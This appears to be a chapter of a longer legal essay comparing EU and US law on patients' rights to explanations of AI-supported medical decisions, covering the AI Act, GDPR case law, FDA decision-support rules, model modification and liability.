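Suppose the woman whose sepsis went unnoticed at triage recovers and asks the hospital why she had to wait. The hospital wants to change the model so that a normal pulse no longer lowers the score of people on beta-blockers. Their legal options depend on whether the hospital is in the European Union or the United States.

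### Her right to an explanation under the AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first is to have a use listed in Annex III, such as the triage of emergency patients. The second is to fall under a product law listed in Annex I, such as either of the EU's two medical device regulations, if that law requires an outside body to assess the system. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI medical devices are high-risk in this second way.

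Only the first route leads to a right to an explanation. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions that a deployer (here, the hospital) bases on output from a system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the hospital for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

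| System | Route to high-risk status | Does Article 86 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Triage score in an emergency department | Annex III | Yes |
| Model that decides who qualifies for public health services | Annex III | Yes |
| Pneumonia detector for chest X-rays | Annex I | No |
| Sepsis alarm for patients already on a ward | Probably Annex I only | Probably not |

Triage software can also be a medical device. The 2026 amendments to the Act cover systems that fall under both annexes and require their makers to follow the assessment procedure in the device law. The amendments do not remove these systems from the Annex III list, so the woman should keep her right.

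Article 86 probably gives patients no right to an explanation when software reads their scans, because such software is high-risk as a device rather than under Annex III. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, reads the article as limited to the areas in Annex III, and the wording supports that reading. Some commentators describe a wider right. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) opens with a patient asking a radiologist why the computer thinks a lung nodule is cancer, and presents the Act as a legal basis for such questions.

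Even the triage patient may learn little. The hospital could answer that the system ranked her as low risk and that staff saw patients with higher scores first. This describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision but doesn't explain why her score was low. Article 86 does not expressly require that explanation.

### When these rules apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most duties for high-risk systems.

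| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, a copy made before the Omnibus, gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, and the Omnibus did not change it. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those it postponed. A hospital could therefore argue that no triage system counts as high-risk before December 2027 and that the right has nothing to attach to yet.

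The Act's rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, except that public authorities must comply by 2030. So a private hospital that keeps using an unchanged triage model from 2026 might never have to explain its decisions under Article 86.

### What her doctor can ask for

Articles 13 and 14 of the Act are meant for the people who use a system, and they cover medical devices as well as triage. Article 13 requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that users can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may be dangerous. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups and information about the training data. The triage doctor would then have some of the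 information she lacked, such as whether the developers had tested the model on patients like hers.

Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's technical means of explaining its output only "where applicable", so a maker that built no such means may have nothing to describe. A maker could comply with a readable model, with heat maps, or perhaps with good documentation alone.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. The article does not require that they be able to edit the model.

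The Omnibus weakened a related duty, which required hospitals and makers to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now "support the development" of that knowledge, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The Commission may also limit Articles 13 and 14 for medical devices if device law already protects patients at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the limits. MedTech Europe (2026), a trade association, wanted to go further by applying the AI requirements only through device law. The European Parliament proposed something similar. Health Action International opposed Parliament's proposal in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), arguing that AI devices would keep the high-risk label but lose "meaningful high-risk obligations". Team-NB, which represents the bodies that assess devices, thinks the proposal would have changed less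 than that, because the same requirements would have moved into device law.

The final Omnibus left devices directly under the Act, but the dispute continues. According to Taylor Wessing, a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework and apply the Act to devices only to a limited extent.

### What data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already applies to her hospital. Article 15 lets her obtain the personal data the hospital holds about her. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats a profile that an organisation has generated about someone as personal data, so she should be able to get her triage score and the findings that went into it. She has this right whether a person or a machine made the decision.

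Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. It refers to Article 22, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone, and restricts them further when they use health data.

The leading case on what this information must contain began with a phone contract. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. The firm told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the court ruled on what she could demand:

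- The firm must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form.
- She must be able to understand which of her data the firm used.
- A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
- The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the firm from explaining it.
- If the firm claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much she may see.

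On the last point, the court struck down an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. If the ruling applied to the woman at triage, a refusal to disclose how the model weighs its inputs would no longer be final.

The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how much a change in her data would have changed the result. The triage patient, for example, might be told that a pulse of 115 instead of 80 would have moved her into the high-risk group. This explanation is short, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model again. It would also direct her doctors to the beta-blocker. She would need a second comparison to learn why her confusion counted for so little.

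Whether the patient can claim these rights depends on how the staff used the score. If a nurse considered it alongside other signs, a person made the decision and Article 22 probably does not apply. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, since the human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their claim to an explanation. Blackman and Veerapen complain that many arguments for explainable AI in medicine confuse using an opaque model with letting it decide alone, and Article 22 does make that distinction.

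She may have an answer in an earlier ruling, the CJEU's 2023 SCHUFA judgment. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. If nurses nearly always followed the order of the triage scores, she could argue that the model had in effect decided how long she waited. The argument is plausible, but SCHUFA concerned lending, and triage staff can examine the patient.

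### Whether the explanation has to be true or useful

The words "actually applied" are the closest EU law comes to requiring faithful explanations. An explanation that sounds sensible but misreports what produced a score does not describe the procedure the hospital applied. The court also held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the mismatch between the good rating it reported and the poor one it had used.

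The CJEU did not set a test for detecting an unfaithful explanation. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had proposed giving the customer the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the firm's account. The CJEU did not adopt this proposal as a general minimum, and it left courts and authorities to examine other people's data case by case. A patient who suspects that an explanation is wrong may therefore need a court or authority to investigate.

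The law also requires only limited evidence that an explanation is useful. Under the GDPR, an explanation must be intelligible enough for the person to contest the decision. Articles 13, 14 and 86 of the AI Act use words such as "interpret" and "meaningful", but none requires a maker to show that the explanation helps people catch more errors. A maker could reasonably have presented the heat maps in Jabbour's experiment as a way of interpreting the output. The heat maps were faithful, but they did not clearly help clinicians reject biased predictions.

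Ankolekar proposes, as good practice, judging an explanation by whether patients can use it. After talking to the doctor, a patient should be able to state what the system recommended, how certain that recommendation was, what the system's main limits are and what the alternatives were. A hospital could test this with a short interview, but no EU law requires explanations to meet this standard.

### The same patient in the United States

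In a US hospital, the woman would have no general federal right to an explanation of an AI-supported decision. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, lets her obtain the records the hospital uses to make decisions about her. These should include the triage score if the hospital kept it, but HIPAA does not require anyone to explain how the model produced it. Some states require more disclosure. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026, for example, requires health-care providers to tell patients when their care involves AI, but not to explain the model's output.

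Federal law deals with explanation mainly through the clinician. Since 2016, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from devices.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
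3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on it.

An opaque model that fails the fourth condition can still be sold, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may regulate it as a device. A model that detects findings in X-rays fails the first condition, so it is a device however well its outputs are explained.

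The FDA's guidance recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language the software's purpose, inputs and underlying logic, the data behind it, and the results of clinical testing. It also recommends showing the clinician relevant facts about the patient, including which data are missing. A note that the model ignores medication would have helped the triage doctor. Urgency matters too, because someone who must act at once may have no time to review anything. In 2022 the FDA gave software that raises an alarm for sepsis as an example of a device.

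The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change gives makers more freedom, but it does not amend the statute, and FDA guidance binds neither the agency nor the makers.

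I think this test gives explanations too much credit. It depends on whether a clinician *can* review the basis for a recommendation, and the statute does not require evidence that clinicians do so or that they notice errors. In the skin and radiology experiments, people who saw written reasons were no better at rejecting wrong advice. A maker could avoid FDA review by adding a persuasive explanation to its software, leaving clinicians with less outside testing to rely on.

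### What record-system vendors must disclose

Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has applied to companies that want federal certification for their electronic health record software. A vendor that supplies a predictive tool as part of its certified software must give users access to 31 items of information about the tool. These include its intended use, uses the vendor warns against, its input features, how well the training data represent different groups, its performance and any external validation.

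These "model cards" describe the model as a whole and don't explain an individual patient's score. They would have been useful to a hospital considering Epic's first sepsis alarm, and the triage doctor could use them to check whether medication is an input. They are meant for the tool's users, so the rule gives patients no right to see them. The rule also sets no minimum accuracy, and a vendor can report that nobody has validated a tool externally. A record system must have a place for this information about other companies' tools, but the system's vendor need not supply information it doesn't have.

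In December 2025 the responsible office in the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing the model card requirement as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation. Vendors' duties continue unless a final rule removes them.

### When the maker changes an approved model

Most AI devices in the US reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The physician's edits to the sepsis model for children would probably need a new clearance if the model were a cleared device, because they change which children set off the alarm.

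Makers can avoid repeated applications with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA approves in advance. It has three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data to use and the results an update must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Suppose a company plans to retrain its sepsis model every year. The plan might allow it to release an update only if the model still catches at least 80% of cases in a fixed test set and does no worse in any age group. An update that met these conditions would not need a new application. An update that caught 78% would fall outside the plan, as would extending an adult model to children. The FDA allows a plan to cover changes at individual sites, so a company could also use one to adapt its model to each hospital's patients.

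Edits like those made with GAM Changer fit this arrangement poorly, because nobody knows in advance which curve a doctor will find suspicious. A maker could still set limits, for example by letting clinicians raise the score for dangerous blood pressures by a fixed amount and then testing the result. A plan that let them redraw any curve as they liked would be harder to justify.

The AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the maker did not foresee in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the maker planned and documented at the start generally do not require one. A significant change to an older system's design brings it under the Act's full requirements, so its owner may prefer to leave a known fault unfixed.

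### When the hospital changes it

A doctor who overrides a score is using the device in the ordinary way, not modifying it. The same is true of a doctor who corrects a finding through a screen that the maker provided for this purpose, as in a concept bottleneck model, or who chooses an alarm threshold within the range that the maker allows.

Under the AI Act, a hospital that edits a model for all later patients becomes its provider if the edit substantially modifies a high-risk system. The hospital then takes on the maker's duties for the system, including risk management, technical documentation and the required assessment. The original maker must cooperate with the hospital and supply the information it needs, and under the Omnibus it can be fined if it doesn't. The Commission may limit these rules for devices too.

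Under the EU's medical device regulation, too, anyone who changes a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations, except a person who adapts it for an individual patient without changing its intended purpose. The regulation also lets health institutions make devices for their own use under lighter rules if they have a quality system, document the device, and justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs. A hospital that builds its own triage model might qualify, but the exemption does not clearly cover a hospital that edits a product it has bought.

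US rules are less clear for hospitals. FDA regulations treat anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use as a remanufacturer, with many of a manufacturer's duties. Licensed practitioners who alter devices solely for use in their own practice do not have to register, but it is uncertain whether that exemption would cover a hospital system that edits a sepsis model used by hundreds of doctors. If the software does not count as a device, the hospital needs no FDA clearance for the edit, and perhaps no outside body will ever check it.

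A hospital that finds a fault in a model is usually safest asking the maker to repair it. In the meantime, the hospital can warn its staff, change the threshold or stop using the score for the affected patients. The woman's hospital, for example, could require a nurse to reassess anyone on a beta-blocker, whatever the model's score.

### Who is liable after harm

Courts have decided few cases about clinicians who relied on AI, so most commentary on liability applies older rules to new facts. In the US and Europe, a negligence claim usually depends on whether the clinician acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have.

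Regulatory approval of the software does not automatically protect a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation. Her defence is stronger if the advice matched accepted practice and weaker if she ignored clear signs against it. A clinician who overrides a correct recommendation is not automatically negligent either, but the patient's lawyer can point to the alert in the record. She has a better defence if she wrote down her reason at the time, such as the beta-blocker, than if she just dismissed the alert.

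A hospital that edits a model could face a new kind of claim, for negligence in how it designed, tested or monitored the edit. The harm could extend to every patient the model scored afterwards. An edit history would help show who made the change and why. It could support the hospital's case if several clinicians had reviewed the edit, or the patient's if nobody had.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects, without proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. This could cover a hospital that edits a model and shares it with others. It is less clear whether it covers a hospital that uses the edited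 model only on its own wards.

The directive could also help a patient who cannot find out how a model works. If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once she shows that it is likely, though the defendant may rebut the presumption. The Commission also proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025, so each country's own law still governs those claims.
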